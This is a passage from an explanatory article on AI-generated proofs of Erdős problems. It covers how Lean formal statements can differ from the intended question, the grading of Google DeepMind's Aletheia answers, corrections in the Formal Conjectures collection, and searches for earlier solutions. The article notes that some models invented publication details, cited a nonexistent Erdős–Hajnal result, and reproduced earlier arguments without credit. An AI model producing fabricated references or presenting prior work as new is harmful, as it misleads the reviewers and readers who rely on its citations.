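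The theorem is that no n with 24 < n ≤ 10<sup>9</sup> has the required property, and its proof uses only the standard axioms. A larger n might still have the property. Finding one would answer the problem yes, but checking finitely many n cannot rule one out. Adamczewski and Bloom still counted Problem 647 as open in August 2026.

Other people's searches go much further. One excluded every n up to 10<sup>12</sup>, and another reached about 9.17 × 10<sup>18</sup>, but the kernel has not checked those computations. The longer search also depends on a mathematical reduction whose Lean part uses compiled calculations and an axiom specific to the problem. Mian and Siddique claim a stronger check over a shorter range. They rebuilt the proofs for n up to 10<sup>7</sup> and 10<sup>8</sup> from source on two further machines and got identical compiled files each time. The kernel has checked the full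 proof up to 10<sup>9</sup> once, on one machine.

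## Comparing the formal statement with the question that was asked

Comparator can confirm that a proof establishes the theorem in the challenge file, but not that this theorem matches the question that was asked. That depends on what the person who posed the question meant, which is usually found in a paper, on a website or in somebody's memory. Lean has no access to any of these.

If the formal statement is false, or harder than the question, people and models waste time trying to prove it. An easier statement does more harm, because a model may prove it, the kernel will accept the proof, and the result will look like a solution to a problem that is still unsolved.

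### How a valid proof can answer the wrong question

Some mismatches come from conventions of the formal language. Lean's natural numbers include no negative numbers, so 0 − 1 needs some other value, and Lean makes it 0. This breaks a rule that everyone learns at school, a − b + b = a. At a = 0 and b = 1, Lean computes 0 − 1 = 0 and then 0 + 1 = 1, which is not a. An author can repair the statement by using the integers, which Lean writes as ℤ, or by requiring that b is at most a:

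```
∀ a b : ℕ, a - b + b = a             -- false
∀ a b : ℤ, a - b + b = a             -- true
∀ a b : ℕ, b ≤ a → a - b + b = a     -- true
```

The unrepaired version is false, so nobody can prove it. A similar convention can also turn a very hard statement into an easy one. Erdős and Ernst Straus conjectured that for every n from 2 upwards, 4/n equals 1/x + 1/y + 1/z for some positive whole numbers x, y and z. For example, 4/5 = 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/20. Number theorists have worked on this for decades. If an author writes the conjecture in Lean using only natural numbers, division drops the remainder, so 4/n is 0 for every n above 4. Since 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/2 is also 0, x = y = z = 2 works for all of these, and n = 2, 3 and 4 are just as easy. Lean would accept this proof, although it doesn't prove the original conjecture. *The exponent 3/4 for the exceptional sets of the equations K/n = 1/x + 1/y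 + 1/z* (2026), a paper on how many exceptions such equations can have, avoids this problem because its formal theorem requires the equation to hold in the rational numbers.

A theorem can also have hypotheses that nothing satisfies. If a theorem begins "let n be an even prime greater than 2", its author can prove any conclusion, even that 2 + 2 = 5, because no such number exists. Logicians call such a theorem vacuous. *Formal Conjectures* (Firsching, Lezeau and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the library of the same name, an open-source collection of mathematical statements in Lean that Google DeepMind maintains. A contributor wanted to define polynomials whose coefficients are all odd and wrote that the coefficient of xⁱ is odd for every i. Lean treats every coefficient above a polynomial's degree as 0, which is even, so no polynomial met the definition and any theorem that assumed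 it would have been vacuous. The corrected definition only requires coefficients up to the degree to be odd.

Missing conditions are harder to see, because a mathematician reading the question supplies them without noticing. In his list of open problems, Ben Green takes two sets A and B of whole numbers from 1 to N, each with at least N<sup>0.49</sup> members, and asks whether some member of A plus some member of B must be composite. If N is 1, both sets can only be {1} and the only sum is 2, which is prime, so the literal answer is no. Green was asking about large N, and the formal statement now includes that condition. The formal statement of Erdős Problem 728 also had a trivial answer until contributors added a missing upper bound.

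Other questions contain a word with several accepted meanings, such as "density", which has caused trouble with Erdős problems. The natural density of a set is the limit of its share of the numbers from 1 to N as N grows. The set of numbers that begin with the digit 1 has no such limit. Its share is one in nine for the numbers from 1 to 999 and about five in nine for those from 1 to 1,999, and it keeps swinging between these values. The set therefore has lower density 1/9 and upper density 5/9, but no natural density. The answer to whether it has positive density is yes for lower or upper density and no for natural density.

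Finally, the source itself can be wrong. Erdős Problem 918 concerns infinite graphs. The symbols ℵ₀, ℵ₁ and ℵ₂ stand for the three smallest infinite sizes, and ℵ₀ is the size of the set of whole numbers. The chromatic number of a graph is the smallest number of colours needed to colour its points so that linked points always differ. The problem asks for a graph with ℵ₂ points and chromatic number ℵ₂ in which every subgraph on ℵ₁ points has chromatic number ℵ₀. But a subgraph can ordinarily leave out links, and one with no links needs only one colour, so on that reading no such graph exists. In a 1968 paper, Erdős and András Hajnal had asked for chromatic number *at most* ℵ₀, and only for induced subgraphs, which keep every link between the chosen points. Erdős dropped both details when he repeated the question in 1969.

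### Google DeepMind's attempt on 700 problems

The best evidence on how often a correct proof fails to answer the question asked comes from proofs in ordinary language. From 2 to 9 December 2025, Feng, Trinh and colleagues ran Aletheia, a research agent that Google DeepMind had built on its Gemini Deep Think model, on all 700 problems that Bloom's website then listed as open (*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, 2026). Aletheia wrote its solutions in prose, and its built-in verifier, which also worked in prose, judged 212 of them potentially correct.

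Mathematicians then graded the 212. They marked 12 as ambiguous, for example because the question was open-ended, which left 200:

| Grade | Answers | Share of the 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Correct, but not an answer to the intended question | 50 | 25% |
| Correct, and an answer to the intended question | 13 | 6.5% |

Of the 63 technically correct answers, 50 (79 per cent) did not address the intended question. The line between flawed and correct answers is somewhat rough, because most of the first graders were not specialists in the relevant fields and worked quickly to reduce the pool to 27 candidates for the experts.

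The 50 cases behind the 79 per cent are only 7 per cent of Bloom's 700 problems, so the figure does not mean that four in five of the problems are badly worded. A model is more likely to solve a question it has misread as an easy one than a hard question it has read correctly. Misreadings are therefore overrepresented among the successes, and the same is likely when people search a list of hard problems with a formal prover.

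Some of the 50 came from omissions or copying errors on the website or in Erdős's own writings. Most arose because nobody had given Aletheia the conventions that Bloom's site uses, and it used a different legitimate meaning of a technical term. One such term was "convolution", a way of combining two functions f and g. The additive convolution at 6 adds up f(a)g(b) over all pairs with a + b = 6, and the Dirichlet convolution does so over all pairs with ab = 6. If f and g always equal 1, and a and b are positive whole numbers, the first gives 5 and the second gives 4. A proof about one convolution therefore doesn't answer a question about the other.

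Feng and colleagues sorted the 13 on-target answers into four categories:

| Category | What Aletheia did | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous resolution | Found the first known correct solution | 652, 1051 |
| Partial AI solution | Found the first known solution to one part of a problem | 654, 935, 1040 |
| Independent rediscovery | Found a solution that people later located in the literature | 397, 659, 1089 |
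| Literature identification | Found that the literature already contained a solution | 333, 591, 705, 992, 1105 |

They claim novelty only for the first two categories, which contain five problems. The number fell from nine because they and the outside experts they consulted found earlier solutions, not because anyone found mistakes in the proofs.

The paper lists three difficulties the team had not expected: faulty or misread questions, the search for earlier solutions, and "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces other people's work from its training without credit. Formal verification, they write, "cannot help with any of these difficulties". Take the faulty or misread questions. If Aletheia had written its 63 correct answers in Lean, with each theorem stated the way Aletheia understood the question, the kernel would have accepted all 63. A formal check would have saved the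 graders from rejecting the 137 flawed answers, but they would still have had to find the 50 correct ones that missed the point of the question.

The claim is too strong if "formal verification" includes writing the statement beforehand. Someone who knows Bloom's conventions can specify the meaning of "convolution" in the formal statement, which leaves a prover only one reading. This would have removed the most common cause of the 50 misses, though it makes the result depend entirely on the person who writes the statement. Feng and colleagues also had a practical reason to work in prose, since very little of the research literature exists in Lean and a formal prover therefore cannot cite most of the theorems it might need.

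### Problem 75, where Erdős's own wording was faulty

Writing the formal statement carefully beforehand doesn't help if the source contains an error nobody has noticed. Problem 75 asks whether there is a graph with chromatic number ℵ₁ such that, for every ε > 0, every subgraph on n points contains an independent set of more than n<sup>1−ε</sup> points once n is large enough. An independent set is a set of points with no links between them.

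Aletheia answered yes, using a 2020 theorem of Chris Lambie-Hanson. For any function f, the theorem provides a graph with chromatic number ℵ₁ in which every finite subgraph that needs k colours, for k of at least 3, has at least f(k) points. Aletheia chose f(k) = 2<sup>2<sup>k−3</sup></sup>, so a subgraph on n points needs at most log₂ log₂ n + 3 colours. Points of the same colour have no links between them, so the most common colour gives an independent set of at least n/(log₂ log₂ n + 3) points. For 65,536 points, seven colours are enough, and one of them covers at least 9,363 points. The double logarithm grows so slowly that the independent set eventually exceeds n<sup>1−ε</sup> for any ε > 0.

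The proof is correct, and the website had copied the question accurately from a 1995 paper by Erdős. Feng and colleagues learned only after consulting outside experts that Erdős had left out a condition in that paper, namely that the graph itself should have only ℵ₁ points. He had stated the condition in a 1982 paper with Hajnal and Endre Szemerédi, and again in another 1995 paper.

A proof of a stronger version shows how much the condition matters. Erdős had also asked for independent sets that contain a fixed share of the n points, and another of the company's models produced a graph with this property. Its points are the pairs (x, y) with x < y from a very large ordered set D, and each (x, y) is linked to each (y, z). To find an independent set among any n of these pairs, we put each member of D that occurs in them into group 1 or group 2 at random, with equal probability, and keep the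 pairs whose first member is in group 1 and whose second is in group 2. Two linked pairs (x, y) and (y, z) can't both be kept, since y would have to be in both groups. Each pair is kept with probability 1/4, so some choice of groups keeps at least n/4 pairs.

The proof makes the chromatic number as large as ℵ₁ by using a set D with 2<sup>ℵ₁</sup> members. This is more than ℵ₁, so the graph is too big for the question Erdős meant to ask. The proof also needs the continuum hypothesis, which the standard axioms neither prove nor refute. People added this assumption to repair an invalid step in the model's version. A kernel would have rejected the invalid step but would not have detected that the graph was too big. Problem 75 is not among the 13.

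### Faulty statements found by a formal prover

Google DeepMind also tried Erdős problems with AlphaProof Nexus, an agent that writes its proofs in Lean. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. Gemini proposes a proof, Lean reports the errors, and Gemini revises the proof. The agent can also send individual steps to AlphaProof, the company's older theorem prover. AlphaProof Nexus started from the 353 Erdős statements then in the Formal Conjectures collection and proved or disproved nine, at a cost of a few hundred dollars each. After each success, experts on the team checked that the Lean statement matched the original problem.

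"Nine Erdős problems" slightly overstates the result, because the nine statements belong to only seven problem numbers. Problems 12 and 741 contribute two parts each. The results for Problems 26 and 138 concern variants of the main question, and the variant of Problem 26 is a generalisation that Erdős never posed. Tsoukalas and colleagues label both as variants. Adamczewski and Bloom faced a related difficulty in choosing statements for their benchmark. Problem 508 asks how many colours are needed to colour the plane so that points at distance 1 always have different colours. The answer is known to be 5, 6 or 7. Their format allows only statements to prove or disprove, so they replaced the question with three conjectures, one for each value. Disproving the conjecture for 5 would leave the original problem open.

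The word "density" was ambiguous in two problems that AlphaProof Nexus worked on, and the team noticed this when they saw the agent's proofs. Problem 125 takes the numbers whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1 and the numbers whose base-4 digits are all 0 or 1, and asks whether the sums of one number from each set have positive density. For both this problem and Problem 741(i), the agent's proofs used natural density. The statement of Problem 125 now refers to lower density and that of 741(i) to upper density. The agent then solved the corrected versions too, and the answer to Problem 125 is no.

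Green's Problem 57 asks whether two particular collections of functions on a group are the same. The agent settled it for real-valued functions, but the team had to ask Green which functions he meant, and he said complex-valued ones. The agent could not immediately solve that version. A numerical search then suggested a counterexample on the group with three elements. The team wrote it as a formal statement, and the agent proved that it works.

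The team also used Gemini to translate 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS) into Lean. Before attempting a conjecture, the agent had to prove that the formal definition of the sequence gives the right first few terms. It then proved 44 conjectures that a manual review found to be correctly translated and previously unproven. The test on the first terms would catch a wrong definition of the sequence but not a wrong claim about it, so the manual review was still necessary. *Language models resolving OEIS conjectures* (Adamczewski, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the best model had settled 147 of the same 492. That count includes Lean proofs of a conjecture's negation, whereas the 44 are all proofs of the conjectures themselves and also passed the manual review, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

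These cases partly counter Feng and colleagues' pessimism about formal methods. A prover searches for any proof of the exact statement, so it often finds a loophole that a human reader would miss. Someone still has to check whether each success was too easy. The method also can't expose loopholes in statements that the prover fails to settle, which were 344 of the 353 in this run.

### How Formal Conjectures corrects its statements

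By late 2026 the Formal Conjectures collection had grown to 7,559 statements, of which 1,642 were open conjectures. Contributors had corrected 291 faulty ones. Firsching and colleagues sort them by where the fault arose:

| Origin of the fault | Type of fault | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Translation into Lean | A condition left out, or the logic of the question changed | 140 |
| Translation into Lean | A misunderstanding of Lean's types or operations | 103 |
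| Translation into Lean | A misunderstanding of how Lean reads a formula | 9 |
| Source too brief | A convention that experts supply without stating it | 23 |
| Source wrong | Wording that changed as people repeated the question | 15 |
| Source wrong | A mathematical mistake in the question | 1 |

Translation accounts for 252 of the 291, or 87 per cent. One of these faults was a misplaced bracket in the Lean version of Problem 1054, which is to determine whether a ratio f(n)/n takes arbitrarily large values. The bracket changed the question to whether the ratio is actually infinite for infinitely many n. The answer to that is trivially no, because each f(n) is a finite number.

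The table covers only the faults that somebody noticed. A Lean expert can spot a misplaced bracket without knowing the subject, but would need to know the literature to see that Erdős left out a condition. The true share of faulty sources may therefore be larger.

Someone with expertise in Lean and the relevant mathematics reviews every contribution before it enters the collection. Reviewers also use language models to compare the Lean version with the source. Contributors add small theorems to test new definitions, and the collection includes 2,144 such theorems. AlphaProof regularly tries to prove and disprove the statements, and any claimed solution to an open conjecture leads to another manual inspection. When the fault is in the original question, the maintainers tell its source, and Bloom regularly adjusts the wording on his website as a result.

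Problem 978 shows how the website can benefit from formalization. It asked whether a polynomial f of degree k takes infinitely many values that are not divisible by the (k − 2)th power of any whole number greater than 1. The answer is obviously no if 2<sup>k−2</sup> divides every value of f. After several attempts to write the problem in Lean, the website's statement explicitly excluded any f whose values are all divisible by p<sup>k−2</sup> for some prime p. It also required k to be greater than 3 and not a power of two.

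Firsching and colleagues audited 100 formal statements, all of them solved problems or supporting results, and still found at least 14 that did not match their source. Seven of these were valid problems at least as hard as the intended ones, and four were impossible to prove. Only three were easier than intended, so a proof of one could give a false impression of success. The sample did not include open conjectures, so their error rate may differ.

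Outside proofs have also tested some statements. The mathematician Boris Alexeev used Aristotle, an AI prover, on the collection's version of Problem 124. The Lean statement mistakenly included an extra hypothesis, but Aristotle's proof never used it, so the theorem held without it. The problem's original wording had a more serious fault, which, according to Feng and colleagues, made the solution follow trivially from known results.

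A collection of formal statements such as Formal Conjectures is most useful when the statement is older than the proof, because the prover's author could not have shaped it. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes theorem uses the Formal Conjectures statement with only technical changes, such as different notation. The official description of the Millennium Problem lists four alternatives, A to D, and the theorem establishes C and D, in which an outside force may act on the fluid.

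### A procedure for reviewers

The reviewer starts with the original question, preferably before reading the formal statement. It saves time to ask the proof's author for a short file that restates the main theorems and a list of the places where the Lean version differs from the written one. *The exponent 3/4 for the exceptional sets of the equations K/n = 1/x + 1/y + 1/z* (November 2026) supplies both. Its Lean project has 25,504 lines, but a 122-line file restates the main theorems. The listed differences include an index that runs over the natural numbers in Lean and over the integers in the text. The paper states that none of the differences affects a conclusion, but this is the author's own judgment, which the reviewer should confirm.

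The reviewer needs to read the theorem's statement and every definition that can affect its meaning. Lean Atlas, a tool by Yanahama and Sannai, lists these definitions automatically. For Carleson's theorem, a result about Fourier series, it reduced the number of declarations to review from 1,963 to 5. Average reductions were between 94 and 99 per cent in three projects that consist mostly of proofs, but far smaller in the cryptography project mentioned earlier. Yanahama and Sannai did not measure how much reviewing time the tool saves.

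Lean Atlas leaves out Mathlib's definitions, on the assumption that they are right. They usually are, but a definition may not mean what the person who wrote the statement thought. Erdős Problem 274 asks about splitting a group into non-overlapping pieces that together contain every element. A contributor to Formal Conjectures used Mathlib's `Partition` for this, which, for subgroups, requires only that the pieces *generate* the group. The even numbers and the multiples of 3 generate all the integers, since 3 − 2 = 1, but neither set contains 1. A reviewer therefore also has to look up the Mathlib definitions in the statement and check which kind of number each variable is.

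**2. Testing small cases.** The reviewer puts 0, 1, the empty set and other extreme values into the statement. Trying N = 1 exposes the missing condition in Green's question about composite sums. The definition of polynomial growth in Formal Conjectures similarly failed at 0. A group has polynomial growth if, for some fixed C and d, at most C·n<sup>d</sup> elements can be reached in n steps using a finite set of generators. The original version required this for n = 0 too. The bound is then 0 for every positive d, but one element, the starting point, can be reached in 0 steps. No infinite group therefore met the definition, although many have polynomial growth.

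When a problem asks for a value, the type of the answer also needs checking. Suppose a file asks the prover to fill the blank in 1/2 · 2 = ___ without naming a type. The answer is 1 for rational numbers but 0 for natural numbers, where division rounds 1/2 down to 0. The prover could therefore change what the question means through its choice of answer. Formal Conjectures prevents this by declaring the type of the answer before the equation.

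**3. Prove easy consequences.** If the statement is right, known results should follow from it, and a prover can often derive them with little computation. The most important test is to prove that something satisfies all the hypotheses, since otherwise the theorem could be vacuous. Trying to disprove the statement is also useful. If a proof of a few lines settles a question that specialists have studied for years, it is more likely to exploit a loophole in the statement than to be a discovery.

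A reviewer can ask the person who posed the question. Green, for example, could say at once that he had meant complex values. If that person has died, the reviewer can compare all the places where the question appeared. The condition missing from Problem 75 was in two other papers. A specialist or the curator of the list can also help. For the FrontierMath Erdős benchmark, Bloom chose among the formal statements when several were available. According to Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the benchmark, he also reviewed those that software had translated.

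If any of these steps leads to a change in the statement, the proof has to go through Comparator again with the new challenge file, and the announcement should mention the change. For example, *h1* (2026), a paper about an automated theorem prover, reports proofs of eight statements from Formal Conjectures and notes that two of them, conjectures about graphs, were proved only after their statements had been corrected.

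## Searching for an earlier solution

A reviewer who knows which question a theorem answers can look for earlier answers to it. The kernel checks every step of a proof, but no search can cover everything mathematicians have written, which includes theses, blog posts and papers that exist only in print. A search can therefore refute a claim of novelty by finding one earlier solution, but it cannot prove the claim.

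A theorem that Lean correctly accepts in January is still valid in June, but by then a result that looked new may have turned out to be forty years old. Feng and colleagues call their classification of new solutions "at best, an upper bound on novelty". The last stage of their study, looking for earlier solutions and checking what Erdős had meant, took the longest. Someone who receives an accepted proof can say at most that nobody has found an earlier one, and should say where people looked.

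### Why Lean cannot do the search

Lean has a command, `exact?`, that looks through the imported library for a theorem that directly proves a given statement. It would be convenient to run something similar on every new theorem and call the theorem new if nothing turned up. One difficulty is that the same fact has many formal statements. Euclid's theorem can take either of these forms:

```
∀ n : ℕ, ∃ p : ℕ, n ≤ p ∧ Nat.Prime p
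{p : ℕ | Nat.Prime p}.Infinite
```

The first is the form used earlier, and the second states that the set of primes is infinite. They are different statements in Lean, and deriving one from the other takes a short proof.

A prover could allow for this by trying to derive the new theorem from the theorems in the library. If a few lines are enough, the result was not really new. Somebody would have to limit the length of the derivation, because every provable theorem follows from the axioms and none would otherwise count as new. A failed attempt would show very little, so this method could never confirm that a theorem is new.

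The bigger difficulty is that little of the research literature exists in Lean. Mathlib has nearly 300,000 theorems, many of them small lemmas, whereas TheoremSearch covers 9 million theorems written in ordinary mathematical prose. Jiang and colleagues also describe PriorProof, which tests whether a proof's techniques already occur in a formal library as it stood on a given date. They warn that a technique's absence from such a library does not certify that it is new. TheoremSearch and a similar search tool, Matlas, cover far more of the literature, but they miss some publications, make errors when extracting theorems from papers, and don't always recognise two statements as equivalent.

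The earlier solutions to Problems 333, 397 and 1089 were in a 1977 journal article, a 2012 olympiad test and a remark in a 1981 article. A comparison with a formal library would have found them only if someone had already translated them into Lean.

### Problem 333 and a paper by Erdős himself

Early on Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, posted a proof to Bloom's website. He and his friend Liam Price had obtained it from GPT-5.2, and they believed it was the first time a language model had solved a previously unsolved Erdős problem entirely by itself. Quanta Magazine reports that a few hours later another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the question in a 1977 paper.

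The problem concerns sets of whole numbers with density zero, meaning that their share of the numbers from 1 to N shrinks towards zero as N grows. A set B is a basis for A if every member of A is the sum of two members of B. About 2√N numbers are enough to produce every number up to N. For N = 10<sup>16</sup>, one can use all numbers below 10<sup>8</sup> and all multiples of 10<sup>8</sup> up to N, about 200 million in total. Erdős and Ronald Graham asked in 1980 whether a set of density zero always has a basis whose size up to N grows more slowly than √N.

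Erdős and Newman (1977), in *Bases for Sets of Integers*, had worked mainly with finite sets. They proved that for almost all sets of n numbers up to N, the smallest basis has at least n/log N or √N/2 members, whichever is smaller. If n is N<sup>0.6</sup>, the set becomes very sparse as N grows, but for large N the smaller bound is √N/2. When N is 10<sup>16</sup>, the set contains about 4 billion numbers and the bound is 50 million, a quarter of the members that are enough for a basis of all the numbers up to N.

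The answer is no, because such sets can be joined together at rapidly growing values of N. The combined set still has density zero, but at each of those values its basis needs at least √N/2 members. The 1977 paper doesn't spell this step out, but says that results for infinite sets generally follow from the finite ones "by the familiar process of condensation".

A keyword search could easily miss *Bases for sets of integers*, because the question is about density zero, whereas the Zentralblatt MATH review of the paper describes sets "of type (n,N)", meaning sets of n elements of which the largest is N. The online review also misstates the relevant theorem, with "max" where it needs the smaller of the two bounds. The claim as printed is false, since the set {a} always has the two-element basis {0, a}.

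Yet the paper was closely related to the problem. Primereboot's *Problem #333*, a copy of the entry on Bloom's site, says that Erdős and Newman proved that a small basis exists when A is the set of squares. It adds that another theorem in their six-page paper implies a negative answer in general, and that Erdős and Graham seem to have overlooked it.

Google DeepMind's agent Aletheia had found the 1977 paper about two weeks before Barreto's post. Its answer repeated the paper's argument and cited the paper in its last line, which is why a member of Feng and colleagues' team could correct the claim so quickly. Barreto and Price had learned that GPT-5.2 made little progress when told that nobody knew the answer, so they worded their prompts to make problems seem easier than they were. That is a sensible way to get a proof, but it doesn't help find out whether one already exists.

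Barreto admitted the mistake and asked the site's users to search the literature harder, adding that he had "fallen for this twice now". His and Price's next solution was to Problem 728, and the first searches found no earlier one.

### Problem 397: the Lean proof came first

The central binomial coefficient C(m) is the number of ways to choose m things from 2m. Its first four values are 2, 6, 20 and 70. Problem 397 asks whether there are only finitely many ways for two products of these numbers to be equal if no m occurs twice. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 397*, the problem's page in Formal Conjectures, credits the negative answer to Neel Somani, "using ChatGPT". For every a from 2 upwards, with c = 8a² + 8a + 1,

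C(a) · C(2a + 2) · C(c) = C(a + 1) · C(2a) · C(c + 1).

For a = 2 this says that C(2) · C(6) · C(49) = C(3) · C(4) · C(50). The proof needs only the rule that C(m + 1)/C(m) = 2(2m + 1)/(m + 1). By this rule, C(2a + 2)/C(2a) divided by C(a + 1)/C(a) is

(4a + 1)(4a + 3)/(2a + 1)²,

and with the chosen c, C(c + 1)/C(c) comes to exactly the same fraction. For a = 2 both are 99/25. Each a gives a different solution, so there are infinitely many.

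Aletheia had produced the same identity in early December 2025, but its developers were still checking the literature when Somani announced his solution. Somani had used GPT-5.2 Pro together with Aristotle, the prover that Boris Alexeev used on Problem 124. The problem turned out to be very close to one from China's 2012 team selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Feng and colleagues call the two "essentially identical" in one place and elsewhere call one a variant of the other. In an online forum thread about the test, one participant complained that the question was too easy.

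A few pieces of evidence suggest that the kernel accepted the proof before anyone noticed the match with an olympiad problem. Feng and colleagues put the solution by GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle first and the discovery of the olympiad problem "even later". Delante's *GPT-5.2 Solves Erdős Problems* (2026), a marketing blog and a weaker source, reports that Somani had Aristotle write the proof in Lean before it reached Terence Tao, who confirmed it. Bloom's site then marked the problem "DISPROVED (LEAN)", according to the blog. primereboot's *Problem #397*, a copy of the site's entry dated 14 January 2026, credits Somani and doesn't mention the olympiad, which Feng and colleagues mention in their paper dated 29 January.

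The Lean proof therefore almost certainly came first, which makes Problem 397 the clearest case of a machine-checked result that was not new. The label "DISPROVED (LEAN)" remained accurate after the discovery, but it never meant that the problem had been unsolved until January.

The same copy of the entry also mentions that someone had asked the question on MathOverflow, a forum for research mathematicians, and that Noam Elkies had replied with a different construction that produces solutions. When the entry was written, it was not clear whether his construction gives infinitely many solutions, though Bloom believed that it can. Neither a forum reply nor a selection test is an obvious place to look for the solution to a research problem, and the people who wrote the test had no reason to mention Erdős.

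### Problem 1089 and answers given in passing

Problem 1089 concerns g, the smallest number such that any g points in d-dimensional space have at least n different distances between them. Erdős wanted to know how fast g grows with d, and whether g/d<sup>n−1</sup> approaches a limit.

Some geometers study the same quantity by asking how many points a set can have if at most s different distances occur between them. They call such a set an s-distance set. If the largest one has M points, any M + 1 points must have at least s + 1 different distances, so Erdős's number is M + 1 when s is n − 1.

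For s = 2 in three dimensions, the six corners of an octahedron work, because any two corners are either neighbours or opposites. A similar construction in d dimensions gives d(d + 1)/2 points, and by a 1983 theorem no such set has more than (d + 1)(d + 2)/2. In 100 dimensions the two numbers are 5,050 and 5,151. Both are close to d²/2, so the limit for n = 3 is 1/2. For any n ≥ 2, the limit is 1/(n − 1)!.

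Aletheia answered the question this way, quoting the 1983 theorem. Feng and colleagues eventually found that Eiichi and Etsuko Bannai had already answered it in a remark in a 1981 paper, apparently without knowing that Erdős had asked. The remark uses another field's terms and isn't the subject of the paper, so there was little for a search engine to match.

An earlier solution can even be older than the question. A Sidon set is a set of whole numbers in which no difference occurs twice. In a perfect difference set, the differences modulo a fixed number give every remainder except 0 exactly once. For example, the differences within {1, 2, 5, 15, 17}, taken modulo 21, give each number from 1 to 20 once. In Problem 707, Erdős conjectured that every finite Sidon set is part of some perfect difference set. Boris Alexeev and Dustin Mixon disproved this in *Forbidden Sidon subsets of perfect difference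 sets* (2025) and noted that Marshall Hall had given a counterexample in passing in 1947, decades before Erdős posed the problem. They found their disproof without AI, so people overlook such remarks too.

Some earlier solutions are not quite complete. Problem 659 asks for n points in the plane that have few different distances overall, although any four of them have at least three. Aletheia's construction is essentially one that Adam Sheffer described on his blog in 2014, but the blog post doesn't rule out one arrangement of four points, a trapezoid whose base is as long as its diagonals. A line of arithmetic excludes it, because the squared distances in the construction are all whole numbers, while such a trapezoid has two squared distances whose ratio is irrational. Feng and colleagues counted the problem as a rediscovery, but they counted Problem 652 as new even though they say it follows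 immediately from published results.

Both decisions are defensible, but they show that novelty is not always a yes-or-no question. A reviewer can avoid the difficulty by naming the closest earlier result and saying what the new proof adds to it.

### A search procedure

The cases suggest an order of work that starts with the cheapest steps.

1. Search for the statement, not for keywords. The reviewer enters the full question into a language model with web access and into a theorem search engine, then repeats the search with a more general version and an equivalent one. For Problem 1089, the useful version asks how large an s-distance set can be. It also helps to search for the answer, such as the identity in Problem 397.
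2. Read the papers that the source cites, and then the later papers that cite the source. For Problem 333, reading one short reference in full would have been enough.
3. Look in other fields and in places where researchers rarely publish. The earlier solutions above include a blog post and an olympiad test. Another problem on Aletheia's list, Problem 705, goes back to a doctoral thesis.
4. Ask specialists, who may know of work that the first three steps missed, as the outside experts did for Feng and colleagues.
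5. Post the result publicly as a proof for which no earlier solution is known, and wait. Readers needed only hours to correct the claim about Problem 333, but the connection between Problem 397 and the olympiad took longer to surface.
6. Record the search: the date, the databases, the exact queries, the models and their versions, and the people who were asked.

The record lets others extend the search instead of repeating it. It also determines how to word the claim. "We found no earlier solution in these databases by this date, and these two specialists knew of none" remains true if an older paper turns up later, unlike "this is the first solution."

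No waiting period can guarantee that an earlier solution would have been found. Somani also used a language model to solve Problem 281, which Erdős and Graham posed in 1980. Shortly afterwards, a user of Bloom's site noticed that the solution follows almost immediately from a theorem of Rogers. The theorem does not seem to be available online, and only three later papers are known to cite it. Feng and colleagues say in their text that the result for 281 turned out to be redundant, but they list it in a table among the new autonomous solutions.

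### What language models add and where they fail

Language models are most useful in the first three steps, because they can recognise when a theorem stated in different terms answers the question, as GPT-5 did for several of the ten problems of October 2025. For Problem 591, which concerns colourings of infinite networks, Aletheia found a general theorem by Rene Schipperus on which infinite sizes have a certain property, then checked that the size in Erdős's question meets the theorem's condition. The check takes a few lines for someone who knows that the theorem exists.

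Models also make up details. For Problem 1105, Aletheia cited a real paper by Long-Tu Yuan that was still unpublished, but invented publication details for it. In a proof for a version of Problem 75, another of the company's models added a remark citing a result of Erdős and Hajnal that does not exist. These errors are easy to catch, since anyone can look for the paper, but the reviewer has to open every reference and read the relevant theorem.

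A missing reference is harder to notice. A model can work through a known argument without naming its source, and the result looks like an original proof. In the reasoning log for Problem 1089, Aletheia mentioned the 1983 paper many times but never opened the 1981 one, so the log alone would not have led anyone to the earlier answer. A reviewer should ask for earlier work in a separate session from the one that produced the proof. GPT-5 Pro named Noga Alon's paper only when somebody asked this way.

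When a model's search finds nothing, the result is only the "soft certificate" that Sawhney and Sellke described. Searching with several models reduces the chance of missing a paper that is online, but no model can find one that isn't, such as the source of Rogers's theorem.

### How often earlier work turned up

Terence Tao started a public wiki where the community recorded AI contributions to the Erdős problems. It is no longer updated, and its latest data are as of 30 June 2026. Jiang and colleagues, including Tao, counted the distinct problems in each category and the rows in the wiki's tables. The row count is often larger because some problems have several rows, for example when different people used different models.

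| Category | What it covers | Distinct problems | Rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | Little human involvement, and no comparable earlier work found | 57 | 61 |
| AI alongside literature | Little human involvement, and comparable earlier work found afterwards | 24 | 25 |
| AI building on literature | Little human involvement, and comparable earlier work known beforehand | 37 | 38 |
| Human–AI collaboration | Significant human involvement, with or without earlier work | 116 | 132 |
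| Literature search | AI helped to look for earlier or related work | 77 | 84 |
| Formalization | Somebody translated a listed proof or result into a formal language | 184 | 185 |
| Rewriting | AI helped with the exposition | 9 | 10 |
| Computation | AI helped with a calculation | 3 | 3 |

This estimate of how often earlier work is found afterwards excludes the cases in which people knew of it from the start. The first two categories remain, with 57 + 24 = 81 problems. Comparable work was found later for 24 of them, or about 30 per cent. Counting rows instead of problems gives 25 of 86, or 29 per cent, so the choice of column makes little difference. If the third category is included, comparable earlier work existed for 61 of 118 problems, slightly more than half.

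The 30 per cent is uncertain. Earlier work that is "comparable" need not contain the same result, so some of the 24 solutions may still have been partly new. Some of the 57 problems probably have earlier solutions that nobody has found, and people had little time to look for earlier solutions to the problems added shortly before the end of June. Jiang and colleagues also point out that the categories overlap, that contributors chose what to list, and that the entries mix full solutions with partial, incorrect and unverified ones. The register also leaves out failed attempts, so it cannot show how often models succeed.

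The figure is similar in Feng and colleagues' smaller sample, where three of the eight on-target answers that Aletheia worked out itself turned out to have earlier solutions. The register covers the same problems, so this isn't independent confirmation. Still, when a model solves an obscure Erdős problem and no earlier solution has been found, it is quite possible that one exists.

### Why simple results are rediscovered most

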